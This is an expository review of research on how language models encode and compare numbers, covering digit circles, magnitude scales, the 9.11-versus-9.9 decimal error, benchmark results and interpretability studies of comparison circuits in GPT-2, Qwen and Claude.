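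In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on addition, with numbers written in different bases. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from the base 10 models, and remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 could be read from the base 15 models. No remainders could be read from the base 16 models. The periods in ordinary language models therefore probably come from people writing numbers in base 10.

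Some of these features have parallels in people, who can tell odd numbers from even ones (a code with a period of 2) and use round numbers as landmarks. But the circles with periods of 5, 10 or 100 have no known human counterpart in number comparison.

### Similarity ratings and spelling

Researchers can study how a model organises numbers from its answers as well as its hidden states. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the numbers' magnitudes and the edit distance between them.

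The researchers measured magnitude with a "log-linear" distance, which is one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. For example, 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, while 800 and 900 are 0.11 apart. They also repeated the questions with each number written as int(331) or str(331), which is how programmers mark a value as a whole number or as text. The table gives the share of variation in the ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the six models.

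| How the number appeared | Magnitude alone | Edit distance alone | Both | Added by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| int(331) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| str(331) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The two measures overlap because numbers that are close in value often share digits, so the last column is the better guide to the influence of spelling. Marking the numbers as whole numbers reduced this influence but did not remove it. Marking them as text made it considerably stronger, but magnitude was still the better predictor.

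The magnitude result supports a relative measure of distance, because magnitude and edit distance together explained only 57 per cent of the variation when ordinary differences replaced that measure. The result does not establish a logarithmic inner scale, since a model could give the same ratings by calculating one number as a proportion of the other.

"Spelling" may also be the wrong name for the other influence. For numbers of equal length, edit distance is usually the number of digits that differ, so a model with a separate code for each digit could produce similar ratings. Comparing pairs such as 331 and 431 with pairs such as 331 and 831 could help distinguish the two explanations. Both pairs have an edit distance of 1, but on a circle of the ten digits, 3 is one step from 4 and five steps from 8.

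The ratings varied considerably between models and notations. For ordinary numerals, magnitude alone explained 78 per cent of the variation for Llama 3.1 70B and edit distance 11 per cent. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, magnitude explained 34 per cent and edit distance 37 per cent. People might also rely on how numbers look when they read an unfamiliar notation, but the study collected no human ratings. In the experiments on how people compare two-digit numbers, the size of each digit matters, whereas edit distance depends only on whether the digits match.

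Marjieh and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden state just before it gave its rating. Linear probes could estimate both kinds of distance, but each probe's output also correlated with the other distance. The magnitude probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with magnitude distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's output had a correlation of 0.53 with magnitude distance and 0.65 with edit distance. This hidden state represents a pair of numbers the model is about to rate, so it is only indirect evidence about how the model represents one number.

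One practical test was whether the appearance of numbers could lead to bad decisions. The prompt described a need for a compound at a certain concentration, and the models had to choose the closer of two test tubes. For a target of 331 parts per million, one tube contained 231, which differs by a single digit but is 100 away, and the other contained 357, which differs by two digits but is only 26 away.

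| Model | Wrong choices, three-digit numbers | Wrong choices, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The other three models fell between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. The smaller Llama model's errors are striking, but they may not all come from spelling, because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time and there was no matched set of questions in which edit distance favoured neither tube.

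GPT-4o's results are a reason to interpret the similarity ratings cautiously. Edit distance alone explained 36 per cent of the variation in its ratings, far more than for Llama 3.1 70B, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube when asked about concentrations. A vague question about similarity may lead a model to factor in how the numbers are written, while a question about concentrations makes it clear that only the amount matters. All six models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

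### The jump at 10 and 100

If a model keeps track of how many digits a numeral has, 9 and 10 should be further apart in its hidden states than their values alone would make them. Cacioli tested this in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using the numbers from 4 to 20. He compared a plain logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed distance whenever two numbers differ in digit count. The second scale fitted the distances better at every main layer of all six models. Digit count accounted for a further 5 to 27 per cent of the variation in distances on average, depending on the model.

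The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step between other neighbours, when a logarithmic scale alone would make it only 1.05 times as large. Several controls make it unlikely that this is an accident of the method:

- There was no comparable jump at 15, where the number of digits stays the same.
- There was no jump between cold and hot temperatures. But as Cacioli points out, that boundary is vague, so this is weaker evidence that meaning plays no part.
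- Made-up words such as "blicket" produced only a very small jump at the matching position, even after the model had read a list giving their order.
- A version of Llama 3 without training to follow instructions showed about the same jump as the finished version.

Splitting numerals into tokens does not fully explain the jump either. Four of the models use an extra token for 10, but Llama 3 uses one token each for 9 and 10 and still shows the jump. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar break at 100 in GPT-J, which has a single token for every number up to 361.

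Cacioli reports that the effect was 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10, and suggests that the extra token explains the increase. This seems doubtful, because the largest increase was in Llama 3, which does not need an extra token at 100. The choice of numbers could explain much of the increase. He tested 100 with numbers from 70 to 130, which cover much less of a logarithmic scale than the 4 to 20 he used for 10. The logarithmic scale alone therefore predicted the distances poorly, so adding the extra term could improve the fit more.

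The jump had a slight effect on answers. Four models almost always chose the larger number, but they were a little more confident when the two numbers had different lengths, even at the same logarithmic distance. In Llama 3, Cacioli pushed hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. In an early layer, this changed the model's confidence by about 0.62, compared with an average confidence of around 8. In a middle layer, it changed confidence by only 0.02, even though the jump was much clearer there.

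This code is probably the closest in this section to something found in people. Length strongly affects how fast people compare long numerals, and when people compare numbers with 55, their response times jump between 49 and 50. The match is only approximate, because the tens digit changes between 49 and 50 but the length doesn't.

### Several codes in one hidden state

Magnitude, circles and spelling can give very different answers about which numbers are close together:

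| Pair | Gap on a natural-log scale | Steps apart on the units circle | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1.61 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 9 | 2.20 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 and 29 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 and 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| 331 and 231 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| 331 and 357 | 0.08 | 4 | 2 |

A single hidden state can hold all of these codes, just as it can hold two scales for magnitude. A number line needs one direction and a circle at most two, so Kantamneni and Tegmark's line and four circles take up no more than nine of the thousands of directions available. If the directions are perpendicular, the model can change one code without disturbing the others. The circles in GPT-J were mostly perpendicular to one another. Hu and colleagues similarly found nearly perpendicular directions for magnitude and for odd and even numbers in Qwen2.5-Math.

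A probe for magnitude and a probe for the last digit can both succeed on the same hidden state, so studies of similar models can reach conclusions that seem to conflict.

Representational similarity analysis, by contrast, usually adds all the codes together, so its result depends on the scale of each one. Suppose a hidden state contains only a number's natural logarithm and two circles of radius 1, one for the tens digit and one for the units. The logarithm then contributes 0.18 to the squared distance between 19 and 29, the tens circle contributes 0.38, and the units circle contributes nothing, so the digits seem to dominate. Halving the radius of both circles would reduce the tens circle's contribution to 0.10 and make magnitude seem dominant, even though the hidden state would contain the same information.

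Cacioli tried to separate such contributions in his study of Weber's law. The logarithm of magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between hidden states, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent. This is good evidence that magnitude is more than a side effect of length. But he did not measure the influence of the digits themselves, so we don't know how much of the remaining variation comes from circles.

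A digit code might also exist only because the model is about to write a digit. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) tests this by splitting a set of directions that affect a model's numerical answers into two parts. The first part, with nine directions, contained everything that directly raises or lowers the scores of the ten digits as the next token, while the other 13 directions had no direct effect on those scores. Those 13 still had a numerical structure, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for random sets of directions that also had no direct effect. The hidden states therefore seem to hold information about number beyond what the model needs to choose its next digit, although the high figure for random directions weakens this evidence.

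How a model represents numbers probably depends on the task. In GPT-J, circles preserved most of what the model needed for addition. Hindupur and colleagues found that comparison in Qwen2.5-7B relied largely on a single direction for each number. The contrast is only suggestive because the models differ, but it would make sense if circles are good for adding and bad for ordering.

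## Errors models make when asked which number is larger

A model's internal codes matter for comparison only if they affect its answers. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for a distance effect in the answers of GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. They asked it whether one animal was bigger or smaller than another, and measured its confidence as the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". GPT-3 was more confident when the animals differed more in size.

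When the researchers asked directly which of two numbers was larger, GPT-3 assigned such high probability to the right answer that they had no differences to measure. They found a distance effect only when they asked indirectly, by setting x and y to number words from "one" to "nine" and then asking whether x was less or greater than y.

The effect of distance on GPT-3's confidence was also small. Shaki and colleagues worded the question about each pair of numbers in 120 ways and treated every wording as a separate observation. Their statistics imply that distance explained about 2 per cent of the variation in confidence for the numbers and 4 per cent for one set of animals. Adding the word "hundred" to both numbers made GPT-3 more confident, which a scale based only on ratios does not predict, because 100 and 200 have the same ratio as 1 and 2.

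GPT-3 showed no distance effect when comparing the order of letters in the alphabet. When comparing the order of months, it showed the reverse effect and was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. People show a distance effect even for abstract orders, so GPT-3 resembled them only when the question was about size.

### Substitutes for reaction time

Accuracy is the most direct substitute for reaction time in a model, because researchers can compare it with human error rates. But it does not distinguish easy questions from hard ones if the model answers them all correctly. Measuring it also requires many different questions, because a model at a temperature of zero always chooses its most probable token and should therefore give the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

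The gap between answer probabilities can reveal differences among correct answers, especially on a logarithmic scale. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look almost identical, but the odds are about 1,000 to 1 and 100,000 to 1. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logical reasoning in which this gap was larger for questions that people answered faster. However, the gap measures how much more likely a model is to produce one continuation of the text than another, which also depends on the wording, and it is closer to a person's confidence than to their response time.

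Developers train reasoning models to write out steps before answering, and the number of tokens in those steps is another measure. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared this number with human response times in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Hu and Wang report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) that the published study tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on seven kinds of problem. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation between token count and response time averaged 0.57. The correlation was 0.97 when calculated from the averages for each kind, though that figure is based on only seven points.

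Critics object that models sometimes write long passages about trivial problems such as 2 + 2, so length may partly reflect a habit of wordiness. They also argue that the written steps may not describe the computation that produces the answer. De Varda accepts this point. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* quotes him as saying that the steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. Critics add that two systems can find the same problems hard but solve them in different ways.

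Hu and Wang tested the first objection with arithmetic. In two open models from OpenAI, reasoning was almost always longer for problems that people find harder, such as adding three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit slowed people down significantly in problems written with numerals but not in those written with words, and the larger model's reasoning showed a similar pattern. This suggests that length reflects more than verbosity. Hu and Wang also found that the correlations with human times stayed the same when they changed the models' "reasoning effort" setting. That result is less informative because the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning for arithmetic.

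The match with human response times varies by task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation that remained after correcting for question length, which matters because longer questions also take people longer to read. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for questions about made-up words.

None of these studies asked models to compare plain numbers, and reasoning length may be a poor measure for that task. A model would probably write the same short sentence for 4 and 5 as for 1 and 9. Fractions require more work. To compare 5/8 with 7/11, a model can multiply 5 by 11 and 7 by 8, and find that 55 is less than 56. Comparing 1/8 with 7/11 takes the same steps, although they are much further apart, so the length of the reasoning would depend on the written procedure and not on how close the fractions are.

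### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known comparison error involves decimals. On 13 July 2024, the Chinese television contest *Singer* ranked Sun Nan, with 13.8 per cent of a vote, above Chanté Moore, with 13.11 per cent. Some viewers objected that 13.11 was the larger number. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans* reports that the news outlet Yicai then asked 12 chatbots whether 9.9 or 9.11 was larger, and eight, including the then-current versions of ChatGPT, Doubao and Kimi, chose 9.11.

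Small changes to the question could change the answer. ChatGPT seemed to do better when Sixth Tone's reporters wrote 13.8 as 13.80. ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly once users specified that they meant "in terms of numerical value", according to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reports that Kimi and another chatbot, Baixiaoying, corrected themselves after a user prompted them to reason in steps.

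One proposed cause is the way models split numerals into tokens. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, points out that 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens would rank 9.11 above 9.9, because 11 is larger than 9. Other explanations involve contexts where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, 11 September is later than 9 September, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. A model could learn that order from text and wrongly apply it to decimals.

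Models answered correctly when the number was written as 13.80, which fits both the token and version-number explanations, since 80 is larger than 11. They also answered correctly when the question included the phrase "numerical value". This favours the idea that models confuse different uses of the same notation, because the phrase clarifies the question without changing how the numerals are split into tokens. But most of the chatbots that Yicai tested also admitted their mistake when reporters just challenged them, so the phrase may not have made the difference.

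### The effect of the prompt format

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta trained to follow instructions, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in different prompt formats. The model was always wrong when the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the answer with "A:", and it was wrong 95 per cent of the time in Meta's official chat format. It was always right when the prompt simply ended with "Answer:". Token splitting can't fully explain this, since the two numerals were the same in every prompt.

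Sandoval also tested four other pairs in the question-and-answer format, and tried to repair the errors by changing the model's internal activity.

| Pair | Answer | Answer after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | No repair needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | No repair needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | No repair needed |

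A model that read the digits after the point as a whole number would get all five pairs wrong. Both failures involve a number ending in ".11", so the cause may be specific to those numerals, but five pairs are too few to tell. Sandoval links the error to the separate digit codes that Levy and Geva found in language models. Those codes alone would not cause the error, because comparing the first digits after the point, 8 and 1, gives the right answer.

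Sandoval fixed the error using the 32 attention heads in layer 10 of this model. Attention heads are the units within each layer that copy information from earlier tokens. When Sandoval took their output from a run with the working prompt and inserted it into a run with a failing prompt, the model answered correctly. The reverse transplant caused the error, and the same procedure in layers 9 and 11 did not fix it. Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to fix the error, that seven were never enough, and that the odd-numbered heads never helped.

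The paper has several problems that make these results hard to trust:

- The repair worked for only one of the two pairs that needed it, although Sandoval describes it as succeeding for 80 per cent of the pairs tested.
- Most of the main results come from 1,000 repeats at a temperature of zero, which amount to little more than one observation each. An error rate of 95 per cent is hard to explain at that setting, and elsewhere the paper gives 100 per cent for the same format.
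- The appendix lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works, which contradicts the main text.
- The introduction states at one point that the repair needs all 32 heads, and at another that eight are enough.
- To find where the error becomes visible, Sandoval tracked the probability of the token "9". Both 9.8 and 9.11 start with that token, so its probability can't show which answer the model favours.
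- The error rates for other models include 95 and 5 per cent, but Sandoval ran each of those models ten times, which can only produce multiples of 10.

The division between even and odd heads is especially doubtful. The numbering is arbitrary, since renumbering the heads would not change what the network computes. If 16 of the 32 heads could repair the error, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about 1 in 600 million. A mistake in the code seems more likely. The effect of the prompt format is easier to believe, because the journalists also found that wording mattered.

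### Children and decimals

Children make a similar mistake. In 1989, Lauren Resnick and colleagues described schoolchildren who treat the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, so that 4.63 seems larger than 4.8. Other children make the opposite mistake and choose the shorter decimal, because they know that hundredths are smaller than tenths. Some adults seem to make the first mistake too. In one online poll about the *Singer* vote, 8 per cent of 5,191 respondents chose 13.11 over 13.8, though some may have been joking.

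The model's errors resemble children's less than the shared wrong answer suggests. A child who follows a rule should make the same mistake on every pair where the rule fails, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on some pairs and got others right. Changing "A:" to "Answer:" would also be unlikely to change a child's answer. To compare children and models properly, researchers would need to give them the same varied set of pairs. These should include pairs such as 4.9 and 4.08, where choosing the longer decimal gives the wrong answer but reading the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the right one.

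### Sorting errors in small transformers

Researchers know little about the text from which chatbots learned to compare decimals, but they can control all of a small model's training data. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to sort lists of four numbers, each with three or four digits. The correct procedure is to compare the numbers' lengths first, and compare digits from the left only if the lengths are equal.

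The models learned to reproduce the lengths of numbers early and then learned the separate digit positions mostly in parallel. These skills seemed to compete. When all the training numbers had four digits, so length no longer mattered, a model learned to put the first digits in order much sooner.

A typical error was to splice two numbers together. Given 6589 and 6682, a model might output 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the list. Zhao and colleagues compared lists in which the number with the larger hundreds digit had the smaller units digit, as in this example, with lists in which it also had the larger units digit, as in 6582 and 6689. The models made splicing errors on 6.63 per cent of the first kind and 3.61 per cent of the second.

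This looks like the compatibility effect in experiments with people, where a digit that should be irrelevant also interferes. But people in those experiments choose between two given numbers, so they can't make up a third.

The training examples also mattered. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on lists of four numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9999. Its almost perfect score on similar lists hid the fact that it got fewer than 10 per cent right when the four numbers all had different lengths, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Nine in ten numbers in that range have four digits, so a training set of 100,000 lists would contain only about two such lists.

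In a separate task, models had to decide whether one four-digit number was larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Early in training, they briefly got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, because they were learning to answer "equal" when digits matched and these pairs share three of their four digits. Accuracy fell most for pairs that differed in the thousands digit, which are the furthest apart. This is the opposite of the distance effect.

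### How well recent models compare numbers

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Qwen2 on 41 combinations of tasks and notations, telling them to answer without written reasoning. The best models chose the larger of two whole numbers with high accuracy unless the numbers were very long. With fractions and scientific notation, average accuracy across tasks was below 20 per cent even for the shortest numbers, but those tasks included arithmetic as well as comparison.

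The models in this test had to write out the larger number in full, so some apparent comparison errors may be copying errors, where a model identified the right number but failed to reproduce it. With the longest decimals, of 61 to 100 digits, the length of their answers was often off by about 30 to 60 digits.

Ni ran the same benchmark on newer models, though these are no longer the most advanced. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers across all tasks.

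| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

These totals understate how well the models compare numbers. The models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the group of tasks that includes comparison, conversion and rounding than on the group that includes arithmetic when the numbers were shorter, and about 27 points higher when they were longer. Ni also measured how long numbers could get before accuracy fell below 90 per cent. GPT-5.4 did well at comparing whole numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle much longer decimals than the other models.

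With more reasoning, Gemini 3's score on longer numbers rose by 28.7 percentage points in arithmetic, but by only 9.3 points in the group that includes comparison. Its overall score for shorter numbers fell, even though it used 21 times as many tokens per question. The test did not cleanly separate answering with written reasoning from answering without it, because the model may have written some of its working in the visible answer when it could not do so beforehand. Visible answers averaged 169 tokens in the minimal reasoning setting and 38 in the high one.

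Ni writes that leading models still often judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, but does not report testing them on that question. Given the results for longer decimals, the error is probably much rarer than it was in 2024.

### Ratio and notation

Changing 13.8 to 13.80 can correct the decimal error, so by this test the error comes from notation. If the model erred because the two magnitudes were close together on its inner scale, the change should not matter, since the value stays the same. The splicing errors also depend on digits, although the test lists did not fully separate the effect of digits from that of distance. For example, 6589 and 6682 are slightly closer together than 6582 and 6689.

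The best evidence that models' errors depend on the ratio between two numbers comes from questions that mix notations. Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered more than 92 per cent of these correctly, and that it made errors at every ratio but especially when the numbers were close. GPT-3's confidence with number words loosely fits this pattern too, though the effect of ratio cannot be separated from the effect of numerical difference using single digits alone.

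With ordinary numerals, Levy and Geva found almost the opposite. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. The third column below shows what a person-like logarithmic scale with a Weber fraction of 0.11 would predict for one example of each kind of pair.

| Digit that differs | Llama 3 8B, all such pairs | Prediction for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 94% | 53% (500 and 505) |
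| Tens | 97% | 65% (500 and 530) |
| Hundreds | 92% | Over 99.9% (200 and 500) |

The model was far better than this scale predicts at separating close numbers, and worse at separating distant ones. A more precise scale could explain the first result but not the second, because it would make errors on the hundreds digit even rarer. The errors therefore do not follow the ratio between the numbers. They may come from the digit codes inside the model, but error rates differ only slightly between the three digits, and using a single wording of the question could have produced those differences.

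## Interventions that trace how a model carries out a comparison

Researchers can rarely work out a model's procedure from its errors alone, so they use causal interventions. Sandoval used one to repair the decimal error, and Cacioli pushed hidden states along a chosen direction. Four other studies trace a comparison through most of its steps.

### How GPT-2 completes a span of years

The earliest detailed account of how a model carries out a comparison is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The researchers gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits most such years into two tokens, so a sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to later years, minus the total for the start year and all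 earlier ones. The score can range from −100 to 100 per cent, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 sentences.

To find which components carry out the comparison, the researchers ran the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01, as in 1701. They then gave one component at a time its activity from the 01 version and left the rest of the network on the original sentence. If the score dropped, that component mattered. They could also restrict the change to a single path, such as one layer's direct effect on the output, to see which components depended on which.

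The model compares the years in two stages. First, seven of its 144 attention heads copy the start year, 32, to the end of the sentence, which in effect raises the score of the token "32" itself. The last four layers then turn this into higher scores for later years. Two of these layers raise the scores of all years after 32, while the final layer raises roughly the first 50 of them, which makes the model less likely to predict a longer war.

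Within those layers, no single unit performs the comparison, for a mathematical reason. Each unit *k* adds a fixed pattern of scores to the possible end years, multiplied by how strongly the unit responds to the start year:

Score added to end year *z*, given start year *y* = Σ *aₖ*(*y*) × *wₖ*(*z*)

One unit can strengthen, weaken or reverse its pattern *wₖ*, but it takes a sum of several patterns to move the cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes. The ten most important units in one layer together gave a rough version of "greater than", and adding more units sharpened it.

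Hanna and colleagues tested the whole mechanism by giving the original sentence only to the paths they had identified and the 1701 version to everything else. The score was 72.7, so the mechanism is nearly sufficient. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6. A negative score would make sense if the mechanism now uses 1701 as the start year, because GPT-2 gives higher probability to years soon after the start year, and most years soon after 1701 come before the real start year.

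The mechanism also worked in some other sentences, including "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and a price range in dollars. But it did not respond reliably to the meaning of the sentence:

- Given "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 always repeated 32. It used a different set of components, although the greater-than mechanism would have given a correct answer.
- Given a sentence in which something ended in 1732 and started in "17", it predicted later years, which is wrong. Here it used exactly the same mechanism as before.
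- It made the same mistake with years BC, where the end year should be the smaller number.

A person who can tell which of two numbers is larger can normally also tell which is smaller, but GPT-2 seems instead to have learned a response to certain kinds of sentence.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism uses a number line. The activity entering the last layers represented the start years in order, but removing the directions that carried this order barely affected the score. Erasing all information about the start year that could be recovered with a weighted sum from the attention heads' output only lowered the score from 81.7 to 64.7. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the last layers could work as a lookup table that maps each start year to a memorised set of later years.

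This is closest to the account of human comparison in which people remember the answers. A blurry inner scale would also give considerable probability to years just before 1732. GPT-2 instead has a sharp cutoff. On average, it gave the year after the start year 6 percentage points more probability than the year before the start year, which is a large gap when the probability is spread over 15 to 20 years or more.

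The mechanism has become a standard example for testing automated methods. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested their method on it and two other tasks, and recovered most of the attention heads that people had found by hand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses it to test AI agents that investigate other models. This work supports the original findings about GPT-2, but doesn't show that newer models work the same way.

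### Two numbers on one plane

Hindupur and colleagues had more success in showing that a model uses an ordered scale. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which chose the larger number in all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. By layer 13 of 28, the linear direction that controls the answer is already present at the first number. When the researchers copied the position along this direction from a run in which the first number was larger into a run in which it was smaller, the model named the first number as the larger in 94 per cent of test cases.

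In layer 14, a single attention head copies the first number's position to the place where the model has just read the second number. It writes the copy along a direction almost perpendicular to the second number's, so the two do not interfere. The two numbers then act as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a plane. Every pair in which the first number is larger lies on one side of a diagonal line. When the researchers moved the point directly, the model's answer changed much as expected from the point's side of the diagonal.

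The model compares the two numbers in two steps rather than directly checking which side of the diagonal the point is on. Some units in layer 14 respond only in limited regions of the plane, such as where the two numbers are close together or both fall in a certain range. Units in layer 15 combine these local results into an answer that holds for the whole range. The researchers identified 12 such units out of nearly 38,000 in the two layers, and holding those 12 fixed greatly weakened the effect of moving the point.

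This procedure is the closest match so far to comparing two points on an inner continuum. The researchers describe the positions with a logarithmic curve, but the procedure would work with any scale on which larger numbers lie further along, as long as both numbers are placed on the same scale. But the model compares two-digit numbers with perfect accuracy, so its accuracy, unlike people's, shows no distance effect.

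The tests provide little evidence about the compatibility effect. The tens digits differed in every pair used for the interventions, so a position that reflected only the tens digits would have passed. The researchers also caution that their search method can find a direction that changes the answer by a shortcut.

With three numbers, the model seems to extend the procedure without keeping a running maximum. It compares each number after the first with the earlier ones and records whether it is the largest so far. A later attention head combines these records to find the answer.

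### When to break a line

Hindupur and colleagues titled their paper *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* in reply to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Anthropic study in which a straight line was not enough to describe how the model represents a quantity. A manifold here is a smooth curve in the space of hidden states. The earlier study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. Near the end of a line, the model has to predict either the next word or a line break. None of the quantities it needs are given in the input, but it has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the width of earlier lines, and then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

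In one example, the current line is 42 characters long and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. When the next word is "tin" instead, the model predicts "tin".

When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight number line. It took six directions to capture 95 per cent of the curve's variation. A probe that used a weighted sum could still read the count from an early layer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. A curve can keep neighbouring counts well apart without requiring enormous values for the largest ones.

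It also allows a different kind of comparison. An attention head sets how much weight a token gets by multiplying two lists of values together and adding up the results. If the model held the count and the width as positions on straight lines, this would give the product of the two, which is a poor measure of how much space is left. On a circle, the head can rotate one position by a fixed angle and check whether it matches the other. The table shows a simplified version in which each character takes up 2 degrees and the head adds 20 degrees to the count. The score is the cosine of the remaining angle between the two positions.

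| Characters so far | Line width | Characters left | Product on straight lines | Score on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 9,000 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 2,000 | −0.77 |

The circle gives a high score whenever about 10 characters are left, whatever the width. Claude's curves are more complicated, but its attention heads do something similar. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and a matching width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but inside one of these heads, the similarity was close to 1 for a count slightly below the width.

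One head can't reliably estimate the space left because it can give similar outputs on either side of the distance at which it responds most strongly. In the simplified version, 5 and 15 characters left both score 0.98, and in the real model, one head could not distinguish 5 from 17. The model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances, which gives a good estimate. It then represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary, much like the plane in Qwen, can separate words that fit from words that don't.

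Gurnee and colleagues tested the account with several interventions. Deleting the six directions that represent the character count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activity for a count of 42 with the average for other counts, and the model changed its decision about the line break accordingly. Altering the estimate of the space left, which needed only two directions, also changed the decision.

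They also disrupted the count by changing the input text. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks a position in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line diverted their attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which misleading context changes how long a line looks, but they do not claim a direct analogy.

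They draw a more specific likeness to biological number codes. They broke the curve down into ten features, each active for a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and compare the features for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. The ranges also widen as the count rises, as they do for the number-tuned cells that Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses to position in openly available models.

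The model's comparison loosely resembles the human one. Widening ranges suggest less precision for longer lines, but Weber's law would require the loss of precision to be proportional to the count. The model also compares by difference, since its heads respond to the same number of remaining characters at every line width. On a human-like scale where only ratios matter, 90 and 100 would be harder to tell apart than 40 and 50. The task is closer to judging by eye whether a word will fit on a birthday card than to comparing written numbers, so approximate judgements of quantity are a fairer human comparison than experiments with digits.

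Together, the two studies suggest that the shape of a model's number code matters only for some comparisons. A position on a line is enough to tell which number is larger, but a curve helps the model tell whether one number is just short of another.

### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

To compare measurements correctly, a model has to combine each number with its unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, by Mutsumi Sasaki and colleagues, tested seven models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The numerals ranged from 0.001 to almost 10,000. Some tests used only metric or only imperial units, and others mixed the two.

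The researchers measured how far apart two quantities are with a margin based on base-10 logarithms. If *r* is the numeral and *s* is the size of the unit:

Margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 in favour of the first quantity and the units contribute 2 in favour of the second. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. In every model and with every set of units, accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell sharply near zero. On its own, this pattern looks like the human distance effect on a logarithmic scale.

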